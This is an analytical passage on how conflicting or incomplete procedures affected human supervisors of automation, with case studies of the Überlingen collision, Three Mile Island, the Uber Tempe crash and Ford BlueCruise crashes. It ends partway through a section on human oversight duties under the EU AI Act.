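At high altitude, a traffic advisory typically comes when *τ* falls to 48 seconds and a resolution advisory when it falls to 35. The two aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots when their resolution advisories came. The formula gives a *τ* of 36 seconds, and the aircraft collided 36 seconds after the advisories.

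| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller begins to tell the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | He finishes speaking as the Tupolev starts down; TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the command to climb, and the commander replies, "He is guiding us down" |
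| 30 | The Tupolev's pilot flying pulls back on the control column |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, then wrongly places the other aircraft on the Tupolev's right |
| 27 | The pilot flying pushes the column forward again |
| 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller misses the message |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot points this out too |
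| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when the advisory came because his copilot had just gone to the lavatory. He switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and descended. He could not report the descent straight away because the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency. When the Boeing's crew did report it, another aircraft was calling the controller on a second frequency.

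Five people sat in the Tupolev's cockpit. They had been discussing the Boeing on their display for more than a minute and a half, so the traffic advisory did not surprise them. The pilot in the left seat was flying, and an instructor in the right seat handled the radio. Official documents disagreed about who was in command. The airline's named the pilot on the left, and the Russian aviation ministry's named the instructor. The BFU treated the instructor as the commander, and he gave the order to descend. Only the copilot spoke up for the advisory, but he had no assigned duties on the flight and sat behind the other pilots.

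The pilot flying was already carrying out the commander's order when TCAS issued its advisory to climb. The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed the advisory if the controller had not spoken first.

### Why the controller was late

The controller worked at the Zurich centre, which was responsible for that part of German airspace. His instruction to the Tupolev's crew to descend came at least a minute too late to keep the aircraft properly separated.

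The controller was covering two workstations because his colleague had gone to rest, which was common on quiet nights. No official procedure allowed one controller to do all the work, but managers had known about the practice for years and tolerated it. A delayed Airbus then needed guidance to Friedrichshafen airport. Technicians had switched off the main telephone system for maintenance and the backup was faulty, so he spent time trying to phone the airport without getting through.

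The maintenance had also removed a visual alert from his radar screen, and he did not know it was missing. The alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe did get an alert and tried to phone him eleven times, without success.

Neither Zurich controller had read the available written directives about the maintenance. Reading them would have made little difference, because they did not explain which equipment the work would affect. The missing information was relevant to monitoring, because a controller who knew that he had no visual alert could have looked at the radar more often or called his colleague back.

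### What the documents required

A pilot who wondered whether the controller or the advisory had priority could have found support for either. The BFU's report reproduces the texts, and these are the main ones:

| Text | In favour of the controller or the pilot's own judgement | In favour of the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO Annex 2, the rules of the air | The commander must take whatever action will best avert a collision | Such action includes manoeuvres based on advisories |
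| ICAO Annex 10, on technical standards | Nothing on this point | Pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory |
| ICAO procedures for aircraft operations | TCAS assists pilots, who keep full authority to choose what to do | Pilots who depart from a controller's instruction because of an advisory must tell him and return to it afterwards |
| Russian national rules | At the same altitude, a pilot with another aircraft on his left descends, and one with it on his right climbs | Nothing on this point |
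| Tu-154M flight manual | Looking out and obeying controllers are the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS is additional | Pilots may not manoeuvre opposite to an advisory |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | TCAS is a "backup" to air traffic control | Pilots must follow an advisory that conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless they invoke emergency authority |

The clearest conflict was in the Tupolev's manual. Once the controller had told the crew to descend and TCAS had commanded a climb, the crew could not obey the controller without breaking the manual's ban on manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command. But the manual also called the response to a climb command a "recommendation".

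The manufacturer's word "backup" was ambiguous. The intended meaning was that TCAS takes over when air traffic control has failed to keep aircraft apart. But the word could also mean that TCAS matters only when no controller is available, and one passage of the Tupolev manual came close to that reading.

The Russian rule would have sent both aircraft the opposite way from their advisories, since the Tupolev had the Boeing on its left. The rule did not apply in Germany, but Ladkin presumes that the Tupolev's crew habitually followed it at home. A leaflet from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities was clearer. It advised pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with a controller's instruction, but it had no legal force for either airline.

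Neither crew had practised responding to a controller who contradicted a TCAS advisory. The Tupolev's pilots had studied TCAS in class and on a parked aircraft, but never in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had practised in a simulator, but their exercises, like those of the industry in general, did not include such a conflict.

### How much did the texts matter?

The BFU named two immediate causes and three systemic ones, without ranking them. The immediate causes were that the controller noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew flew against the advisory. The systemic causes were that the rules and manuals were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory", that Zurich's managers had not ensured that controllers staffed every open workstation at night, and that they had tolerated leaving one controller to work alone.

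The evidence for the controller's part is stronger. If he had kept the aircraft the required distance apart, neither crew would have received an advisory, and the conflict between the texts would not have mattered that night. The BFU says that keeping them apart would certainly have prevented the accident.

The texts could have contributed only by influencing the commander's decision, and he died in the collision. The BFU suggests three possible reasons for that decision, alone or in combination. He may have trusted controllers too much to question them, doubted that an advisory entitled him to disobey a controller, or not known that the other crew would normally receive the opposite command. A clear rule would have resolved the doubt, but it might not have changed his trust in controllers. Nobody in the recorded conversation mentioned a rule about whether the advisory or the controller had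 priority.

A better manual would plausibly have saved the aircraft, but this is an inference, while the late instruction and the absence of a second controller are documented.

### Giving the advisory priority

Either source of instructions would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. The rough figures below show the vertical distance between the aircraft in each case.

| | Boeing descends, as TCAS commanded | Boeing stays level, as the controller had cleared it |
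|---|---|---|
| Tupolev descends, as the controller instructed | Collision | About 1,100 feet |
| Tupolev climbs, as TCAS commanded | About 1,500 feet | About 700 feet |

The figure of 1,100 feet is the height the Tupolev had lost when the planes collided. The other two figures assume that a crew starts to respond after five seconds and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute, as the designers of TCAS intended. The figures suggest that it matters a great deal that both crews follow the same source, whichever it is.

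The BFU had good reasons for choosing TCAS. A resolution advisory comes only when other means of keeping aircraft apart, including the controller, have failed. TCAS coordinates the two aircraft's manoeuvres, whereas a controller does not know about an advisory until a pilot reports it. The controller's information can also be out of date. Zurich's radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, and the controller told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet after it had left that altitude.

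In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever a controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. ICAO changed its operating procedures accordingly in November 2003. Pilots had to follow an advisory even when it conflicted with a controller's instruction, and could not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. In May 2004, the BFU asked ICAO to make all its documents on the subject uniform and unambiguous. Later guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, uses the word "shall" for the crew's response.

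### Ladkin's objection

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, admired the BFU's work on the conflicting texts, but in a letter to the magazine *Flight International* he called its proposal to make the manoeuvres mandatory "misguided".

Ladkin's main argument was that nobody should force pilots to obey a system that is not known to work. Researchers had proved the TCAS logic correct for two aircraft, but not for three. He described two aircraft flying towards each other at the same altitude while a third descends on them. TCAS might instruct one of the first two to climb and the other to descend. It would then have to separate the climbing aircraft from the third, perhaps by sending the third down towards the one already descending. Ladkin could not establish whether the logic resolves this case.

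Ladkin also pointed to a fault in the two-aircraft case. TCAS can reverse its commands if the aircraft stay on a collision course, but at Überlingen it did not. According to the BFU, a reversal required, among other things, a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending at nearly the same height, so they never met this condition. He reasonably concluded that the criteria were faulty, since the aircraft plainly needed a reversal. A later version of the software changed the criteria.

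Ladkin argues that the controller's mistake about the other aircraft's position could have made descending a rational choice. The crew could see the Boeing on their left, so when the controller reported traffic on their right, they had reason to believe there was a third aircraft that neither they nor TCAS could detect. Climbing might have taken them into its path. Ladkin does not claim that the commander reasoned this way. The timing makes this a poor explanation of the commander's original decision, because he had ordered the descent and dismissed the advisory before the controller made the mistake, but it might help explain why he did not change his mind.

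The BFU's reasoning contains the best answer to Ladkin. A pilot has to do something, so the advisory only needs to be better than his own judgement. At night and at that altitude, neither crew could judge the other aircraft's height by eye until a few seconds before the collision. An algorithm that works for two aircraft and might fail for three is probably still safer than a guess. It also protects people only if each crew can count on the other to follow it. The BFU's rule still left the commander some discretion, because it had an exception for danger.

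Ladkin's objection is a better argument for more analysis than against the rule. He agreed that the instructions should stop contradicting each other, at least enough that any two crews whose aircraft meet would understand them the same way. He also suggested that TCAS notify the controller automatically, and the BFU recommended developing such a link.

### Was a clear rule enough?

On 10 June 2011, a controller's error put a Germanwings Airbus and a Hahn Air business jet on conflicting paths near Bern. *A319 / PRM1, en-route, near Fribourg Switzerland, 2011*, published by SKYbrary, reports that the Hahn Air pilots' collision-avoidance system told them to climb and that, while this command was still in force, a controller cleared them to descend. They descended, contrary to their company's procedures. The aircraft passed 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically,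 and neither crew saw the other aircraft. Both Hahn Air pilots were experienced and held management positions, and the investigators could not explain why they descended. FlightGlobal noted the incident's resemblance to the 2002 Überlingen collision.

A year later, also at Bern, the crew of a Fokker 100 followed neither their first advisory nor a revised one, and came within 75 feet of a helicopter's altitude. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report No. 2220* (2014) attributes the conflict to the crew's failure to follow the advisories. The airport's automatic conflict alert had been out of use for years.

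These cases show that pilots can break a clear rule. In a study for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) measured how often they do, using a year of radar recordings that covered about nine million flight hours. FlightGlobal reported that only 38 per cent of crews were complying correctly eight seconds after the first advisory. Nearly 24 per cent were not following the command, and 33 per cent were moving in the opposite direction. For plain commands to climb or descend, correct compliance never exceeded 30 per cent, however long the advisory lasted.

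Those figures do not mean that most pilots ignore TCAS. According to *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020), a slide presentation of the study, "not followed" includes crews who went the right way but too slowly. Many other crews responded late. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski report that compliance was much better after 12 seconds, though crews still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly.

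Pilots themselves report fewer problems. In the *TCAS RA Survey*, which covered the five years to 2017, about 15 per cent of pilots who had received an advisory had been on a flight where the crew did not follow one. Some pilots may think they complied when radar would show that they climbed too gently.

The radar study is also a poor test of the priority rule, because its published results do not separate cases where a controller contradicted the advisory. There is no comparable figure from before 2003, so the study cannot show whether the rule helped. An earlier Eurocontrol study, described by Fortune (2015), found that roughly 25 per cent of pilots failed to take the correct action. The radar study's figure is higher, but that need not mean pilots got worse if the two studies used different criteria. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder with the pilots' federation, treats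 the newer results as consistent with previous studies.

Some of the errors came from the wording of the commands. TCAS used to tell pilots to "adjust vertical speed", which did not specify a direction. Learmount describes an Airbus pilot who was already climbing, responded to this command by climbing much faster, and nearly collided with another aircraft. The same later software replaced the phrase with "level off". A rule about priority does not help a pilot who accepts the command but misunderstands it, or who has never practised flying it.

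### The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania also overrode an automatic system that was responding correctly. Early on 28 March 1979, a fault stopped the flow of water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened as it should, but then stuck open. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light going out showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

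About two minutes later, emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the escaping water. The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser tank, which was rising. A rising level normally suggests that the circuit has plenty of water, but this leak was at the top of the pressuriser. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the circuit boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the tank. The level therefore rose while the reactor was losing coolant, and no instrument showed the water level in the reactor vessel.

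The operators had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. The plant's procedures also prohibited this. Within a few minutes they had shut down one emergency pump and cut most of the flow from the other. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor core melted.

President Carter appointed a commission chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979 that the accident would have remained minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not put the blame mainly on them. It described the applicable procedures as "at least very confusing" and found that operators could read them in a way that led to the actions they took. It also criticised the operators' training, the design of the control room, the companies involved and the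 federal regulator.

The Kemeny Commission found a conflict between two other procedures. In one, a temperature of 200 degrees Fahrenheit in the pipe beyond the relief valve indicated that the valve was open. The other required operators to shut a second valve, which would have stopped the leak, when the temperature reached 130 degrees. The pipe had been running hot because of a small leak, so the operators were used to high readings and did not act on them.

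The rule about the pressuriser was sensible in normal operation, but it did not specify what operators should do when the level was high and the pressure was low, or which of the two mattered more. Crews that Roth and colleagues later tested in a simulator had similar difficulty with a leaking relief valve and a vague caution about the emergency pumps.

The evidence that instructions contributed to the error is better for Three Mile Island than for Überlingen, because another crew had already made the same mistake under similar instructions, which makes it harder to attribute to one careless shift. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The operators saw the pressuriser level rise and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and they found the valve in about 20 minutes, so there was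 no serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memorandum that the outcome could have been much worse, and asked for clear instructions to operators. The operators at Three Mile Island still had not received any when their accident happened thirteen months later.

Sometimes operators lack an instruction because nobody has noticed they need one. In June 2024, the New Zealand ferry *Aratere* ran aground soon after leaving Picton. The country's Transport Accident Investigation Commission reported in 2026 that the company running the ferry had introduced a new steering system without fully identifying how its operation differed from the old one's. A company can't write a procedure for a difference it hasn't found, and its crews may keep habits that suited the old equipment.

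### What an accident can reveal about cause

Investigators often test a possible cause by asking whether the accident would have happened without it. Ladkin applied this test to Überlingen and concluded that the use of TCAS was itself a cause, because the Boeing would otherwise have stayed level. He is right, but the test cannot be used to rank causes, because so many events pass it. The aircraft would probably also have missed each other if the controller had not given his instruction, if the telephones had been working, or if the Airbus had not been delayed.

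The causes an investigator emphasizes also depend on where the timeline starts. In *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, a study for Eurocontrol, Johnson (2004) observed that the BFU's summary timeline began less than 14 minutes before the collision and covered events in the two cockpits. He rebuilt it from the moment the controllers came on duty, nearly four hours before the collision, and decided that even this was too late. His version gave more weight to the maintenance work and the lack of a proper risk assessment beforehand. Johnson did not dispute the BFU's facts, but he was looking for lessons about air traffic management and found more of them in a longer timeline.

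In hindsight, the sentence in the Tupolev's manual that bans manoeuvres opposite to the advisory stands out, because following it would have saved the aircraft. The commander had a few seconds, an urgent instruction from a controller, and a manual that also described such instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision. He was in the double bind that Dekker describes, because if he had followed the advisory and the controller had turned out to be right, investigators might have asked why he ignored the controller.

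The two crews at Überlingen differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of their procedures. The Boeing's airline based its training on an American circular that the BFU considered clear, and its crew followed its advisory, while the Tupolev's crew had contradictory texts and did not follow its own. But only the Tupolev's crew had an instruction from the controller that conflicted with its advisory. The crews also differed in simulator training and in how many people were in the cockpit.

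A larger set of accidents would not solve the problem without a comparison group. If 45 per cent of airlines had contradictory policies, as in ICAO's excerpts, investigators would find contradictions after about nine of every 20 accidents even if the contradictions had no effect on safety. Finding them after 12 of 20 would not be strong evidence of an effect, because chance alone would produce 12 or more about 13 per cent of the time.

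Eurocontrol's radar recordings could provide a comparison group, because they include flights that ended safely. Researchers would have to match the recordings with the airlines' manuals and what the controllers said at the time.

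## What are people in automated cars told to watch?

People in automated cars usually get a simpler instruction than the pilots at Überlingen had: watch the road and be ready to take over. Three fatal American crashes, all investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), show that this instruction can be inadequate on its own. In each crash, the person in the driver's seat had a written duty to watch the road while the car drove, but failed to react to a hazard that an attentive driver would probably have had time to notice. One of these people was a trained employee testing a car for Uber, and the other two were members of the public driving Fords.

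### The test operator in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Experimental software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving the car, and an operator sat behind the wheel. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking and left emergency braking to the operator.

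The operator was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, which covers how Uber ran its tests, lists the duties of the cars' operators. They had to observe everything the car did, "hover" over the steering wheel and brake at all times, and take over if the car did anything unsafe. They also had to tag errors and near misses on a tablet, complete reports for the engineers and represent the technology to the public.

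These duties partly conflict. An operator can't keep both hands over the wheel while tapping a tablet, and she will probably look away from the road to tap it. The list does not specify whether she should tag an error immediately or wait until the car has stopped.

Uber's disciplinary policy made this worse, at least on paper. It treated any physical use of a phone or other electronic device in a moving test car as a critical infraction, punishable by dismissal, and it gave a tablet as an example. Read literally, the policy meant that an operator could be fired for tagging an error as Uber required. Uber presumably meant personal devices, so the policy could charitably be called ambiguous rather than contradictory. After the crash, an internal audit recommended reinforcing clear guidelines on using personal devices for work and private purposes.

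### From two operators to one

When the operator joined Uber in June 2017, the company trained operators for two roles, pilot and co-pilot. The pilot watched the car's driving and took over when necessary. The co-pilot looked out for abnormal driving, called out road signs, helped with navigation and talked to the base. Uber began to phase out the co-pilot role that autumn, and the operator began working alone on 25 October.

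An operator working alone had to watch the road and do whatever remained of the co-pilot's job. She also no longer had a colleague beside her who could see where she was looking. Partners were an unreliable safeguard in the experiments on paired monitors, but a colleague in the next seat probably makes it harder to look at a phone for long.

The NTSB file also records that the Advanced Technologies Group had no formal safety plan, no standard operating procedure and no manager in charge of operational safety. For general safety guidance, it relied on Uber's company values, such as "We do the right thing. Period." An operator could not work out from these values how long they were allowed to look at a tablet. But Uber had written policies on phones, seat belts and driving hours, and it gave new operators three weeks of training and a final exam. Operators had many instructions, but no single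 document that collected and ranked them.

### A clear rule that the operator broke

Unclear duties can't fully explain the crash, because Uber had explicit rules on phones. Its policy banned hand-held phones in test cars and allowed only mounted, hands-free devices for official tasks such as navigation. A phone lying in the console is arguably not hand-held, but the policy did not allow drivers to look at a personal phone. Investigators who visited the Tempe site found posters beside the drivers' lounge with the words "Cell phone usage is not allowed in the left seat".

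Uber kept poor records of her training. It had no signed acknowledgement from her of either the phone policy or the disciplinary policy. The file dates her training on phone use to the week of 12 June 2017, before her listed hiring date of 23 June. She had, however, signed a general statement that she understood the company's rules and would follow them. It is hard to believe that she thought she was allowed to watch her phone while the car drove.

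Uber did not enforce the rule strictly. The Tempe site had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, or about 16 operators for each supervisor. The car had a camera facing the operator, but Uber introduced real-time monitoring for distraction only after the crash. The operator had no disciplinary record and had earned a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Either she had followed the rule until shortly before the crash, or her supervisors had not noticed her breaking it.

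The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of adequate measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs also contributed, as did Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

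The NTSB called long visual distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". This is plausible, since the operator had driven the same test route 73 times and spent 152 hours in cars that were driving themselves, and such experience can lead people to check less. But drivers also look at phones in ordinary cars, so her behaviour alone does not prove that she had come to trust the automation too much. She looked down for longer than any sensible standard would allow, so the usual difficulty of deciding how often someone should have looked hardly arises here.

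Her working hours may have made the job harder. She worked from 4 pm to 2.30 am, and Uber allowed up to four and a half hours of driving before a compulsory break. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited operators to four hours a shift in the driver's seat, with no more than two at a stretch. It also put a second operator back in every car, switched Volvo's safety systems on and kept to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Because Uber made these changes together, no one could tell from later results which of them helped.

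### What Ford required of its drivers

The Ford drivers used BlueCruise, which steers the car and controls its speed but requires the driver to supervise it constantly. In its hands-free mode, available on approved highways at up to 80 mph, the driver may let go of the wheel but must still watch the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) quotes Ford's manual: "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times."

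A camera on the steering column checked where the driver was looking, but by a much looser standard. It counted her as distracted only if she looked away continuously for more than five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. The NTSB compared this with the current requirements for a top rating from Euro NCAP, the European programme that assesses the safety of new cars.

| | Ford's system in the two cars | Euro NCAP's requirements |
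|---|---|---|
| Continuous look away before an alert | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not added up | Alert after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road needed to restart the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for the 10-second total |
| Phone held at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Must detect it |

Under Ford's rule, a driver could look at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds in every 5.2, or about 4 per cent of the time, without setting off an alarm. Under Euro NCAP's rule, she can look away for a total of just under 10 seconds before she has to look at the road for 2 seconds, so she must watch it for at least 2 seconds in every 12, or about 17 per cent of the time. Both figures are far below the constant attention that Ford's manual required.

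A driver who glances at the road very briefly may also miss a hazard. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which people briefly viewed road scenes, 1 per cent of which contained a hazard. They missed 57 per cent of the sudden, obvious hazards. A driver can therefore pass the camera's check without seeing a stopped car ahead.

### San Antonio

At 9.48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked. The Honda's driver died. He had a very high blood alcohol level, which may be why he had stopped.

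The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the five seconds before the impact, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds. He looked back at the road for 0.4 seconds after each of the first two glances and for 0.2 seconds after the third. The monitoring system gave no alarm in that time and recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

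The camera had caught longer looks away, setting off alarms 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after his eyes had been off the road for at least five seconds. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. A system that added up his glances would probably have warned him again. Another warning might not have saved the Honda's driver, because the alarm eight seconds before the crash had made the other driver look back at the road only briefly.

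He did respond to a different kind of prompt. Twice earlier in the trip, BlueCruise had switched from hands-free mode to the mode that requires hands on the wheel, and displayed an alert. Both times, the car detected his hands on the wheel within two seconds, so he evidently understood that his duties changed with the mode.

The NTSB concluded that the navigation screen had distracted the driver and that he relied too much on the automation. It based the second conclusion on his pattern of glances, the earlier alarms, and signs that he understood the system. He had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles. An attentive driver would have had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds, and the driver of a car ahead had swerved around it.

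The evidence of overreliance is less direct than the evidence of distraction. People following directions look at screens in ordinary cars too, and nobody knows how this man would have behaved without BlueCruise. The NTSB cites several studies of everyday driving in which people did more unrelated things and looked away for longer when a system like BlueCruise was on. These studies make overreliance a reasonable explanation for his behaviour, but they can't confirm it in his case.

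### Philadelphia

The other crash is weaker evidence about instructions, because the driver was drunk and speeding. At 3.16 am on 3 March 2024, another Mach-E in hands-free mode ran into two stopped cars on a motorway in Philadelphia and killed both their drivers. The Mach-E was doing 72 mph through a roadworks zone with a limit of 45. The NTSB estimated the Mach-E driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. She had also used cannabis, which may have impaired her further.

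The camera recorded her as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. But a picture it took two seconds before the crash shows her holding a dark, rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had one of their own men sit in a similar car and look at a phone held in the same position. The system consistently registered him as watching the road.

The NTSB concluded that the driver was probably using her phone, though it could not examine the phone and her call records show no conversation at the time. It also found that she relied too much on BlueCruise. It based this partly on the phone's position, which would have let her avoid alarms. This evidence is weaker than in San Antonio, since she may have held the phone in that position just because it was comfortable.

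Her speeding cut the time she had to see the stopped cars from nearly eight seconds to about five. She may have had even less time, because another car swerved out of the lane ahead of her shortly before the crash. The NTSB listed the speeding as a contributing factor, along with Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run without the function that adjusts the car's speed to the limit. Even with that function on, Ford let drivers set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit.

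Probably no wording in a manual would have kept this driver safe. The crash is better evidence about what the camera could miss than about what drivers believe.

### What the manual left out

Ford's manual clearly told drivers to watch the road, but was less clear about what the car might fail to detect. Above 65 mph, the cruise control did not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors had never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this limit because the sensors could mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped vehicle, and braking suddenly and unnecessarily would endanger the traffic behind. The manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not mention the limit.

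The manual said that automatic emergency braking, a separate system, could detect stationary vehicles at any speed up to the car's maximum, but that darkness could reduce its performance. The NTSB called this "somewhat conflicting information" and found it unclear whether drivers should have expected the system to work in these crashes. Ford's engineers told investigators that, at high speed in the dark, current sensors were unlikely to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to trigger braking.

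A driver who relied on the manual could therefore know that she had to watch the road but not that stopped cars were one of the main things to watch for. This procedural gap might matter, since Bagheri and Jamieson's participants seemed to benefit from this kind of information. In San Antonio, though, the driver's main problem was that he was looking at a screen. The NTSB did not interview either Ford driver, so it could not ask whether they had read the manual.

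### The name, the advertising and the alarm

A driver learns what she has to do from several sources, and she may consult the manual least. The term "hands-free" correctly implies that she can take her hands off the wheel, but it doesn't specify whether she must keep watching the road. She could reasonably suppose that a car she doesn't have to steer also needs less watching.

The alarm gives her feedback much more often. If she reads the screen for four seconds and no alarm sounds, she learns that four seconds is acceptable in practice, whatever the manual requires. The camera affects her much as the examiners affected airline pilots. Its designers may have chosen five seconds to avoid annoying drivers with constant alarms, but a driver could easily take it for a safe limit.

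Advertising might strengthen the same impression. The NTSB says that marketing for such cars "may" contribute to drivers' misperceptions, but it does not trace either crash to an advertisement. On manuals in general, it found that manufacturers' expectations often differ considerably from the way people use these systems.

Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), whose survey the NTSB cites, asked owners of cars from three manufacturers about their partial automation systems. The share who were comfortable treating the system as fully self-driving ranged from 12 per cent for one manufacturer to 52 per cent for another, although all three systems required supervision. Owners who were more comfortable with this also reported doing more things unrelated to driving while at the wheel.

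The survey can't show how much of that difference comes from a system's name. The manufacturers' systems also differ in how well they steer and how they check on the driver, and each company may attract a different kind of customer. To isolate the effect of the name, researchers would have to describe the same system to different people under different names and then ask what the driver has to do.

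Design seems to affect what drivers do, even within one company's cars. Reagan and colleagues (2025) found that drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with the company's later system, which steered for longer without interruption, than with its earlier one. A better system may need stronger reminders because the driver has fewer reasons to stay involved.

Drivers also break instructions that leave little room for doubt. In another study cited by the NTSB, Mueller and colleagues (2025) followed people using systems that required hands on the wheel. On average, drivers got a hands-off-wheel warning every 3.2 miles, or about every three minutes at 60 mph. Some may have held the wheel too lightly for the car to detect, but it is unlikely that most had misunderstood the rule.

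Watching the road is not always enough to prevent a crash. Victor and colleagues (2018) found that drivers could see a hazard ahead and still hit it because they expected the car to deal with it. These drivers followed the manual's instruction on where to look, but such an instruction does not tell drivers when to intervene, and they did not realise that they had to.

### Would training have helped?

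Teaching drivers about a system's limits is probably useful, but the NTSB considers it only a first step. Over many uneventful miles, a driver learns which stretches of road the car handles well and may stop paying attention on them. The San Antonio driver was familiar with his car and crashed on a straight road with little traffic.

The NTSB says that a lack of familiarity was not a factor in either crash. That seems right for San Antonio, but it is too strong for Philadelphia, because the investigators could not establish how much experience the driver had with the car.

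The investigation led to six new recommendations. Two are addressed to Ford. One is to make the camera add up short glances and recognise a phone held in front of the driver. The other is to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running and to limit speeding. The remaining four are for the US Department of Transportation and its road safety agency to set guidelines on partial automation and rules on driver monitoring, data recording and crash notification. None of the six involves rewriting Ford's manual or changing its advertising.

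The NTSB prefers design changes because it thinks warnings against inattention have limited effect. The crashes support this view about general warnings, since all three drivers had a written duty to pay attention. But it is a less convincing reason to leave specific facts out of a manual. A sentence saying that above 65 mph the cruise control will not slow for a stopped car would cost Ford almost nothing, and it would tell drivers something they could not safely discover themselves.

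## What are people who oversee AI systems told to do?

A benefits officer who checks an AI system's recommendations can get her duties from the law, the provider's instructions for use, her employer's policy, her profession's rules and her performance targets. The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on the company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it, and hardly any on the officer. Her tasks therefore depend largely on how those two organisations turn their duties into instructions.

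In a hypothetical city welfare office, an AI system reads applications for housing support and recommends whether to pay, refuse or investigate, and an official makes the decision. The EU's AI Act, which sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, would apply there. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists eight areas in which a system's purpose can make it high-risk, including essential services, employment and law enforcement. A hospital clinician's diagnostic software can come under the same requirements because it is part of a medical device.

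The office can't avoid these requirements by having an officer approve each decision. Under draft European Commission guidelines described in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a system stays high-risk even when a person takes part in the decision. The drafts were open for comment until 23 June 2026, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

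### What the provider has to design and describe

Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Providers can build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the organisation using it to carry out, or both. Article 14 also lists what providers must enable overseers to do, and the list matches the steps of monitoring fairly well.

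| Step | What the provider has to enable | What the text leaves open for the benefits officer |
|---|---|---|
| Know what to expect | Understanding the system's relevant capacities and limitations | How much she has to know about unusual applications |
| Look | "Duly" monitoring its operation | Whether she has to read every application |
| Compare | Interpreting its output correctly | Whether to compare it with the file or with a decision she has reached herself |
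| Judge | Detecting anomalies, and staying aware of automation bias | What counts as an anomaly |
| Intervene | Overriding the output, or halting the system in a safe state | What a "safe state" is for an applicant who needs money this week |

The last column is an inference from the wording. Some of these gaps are unavoidable, since a law that covers both exam grading and border control could hardly prescribe how often overseers should check a system. Article 14 requires measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, which leaves the details to the instructions for use.

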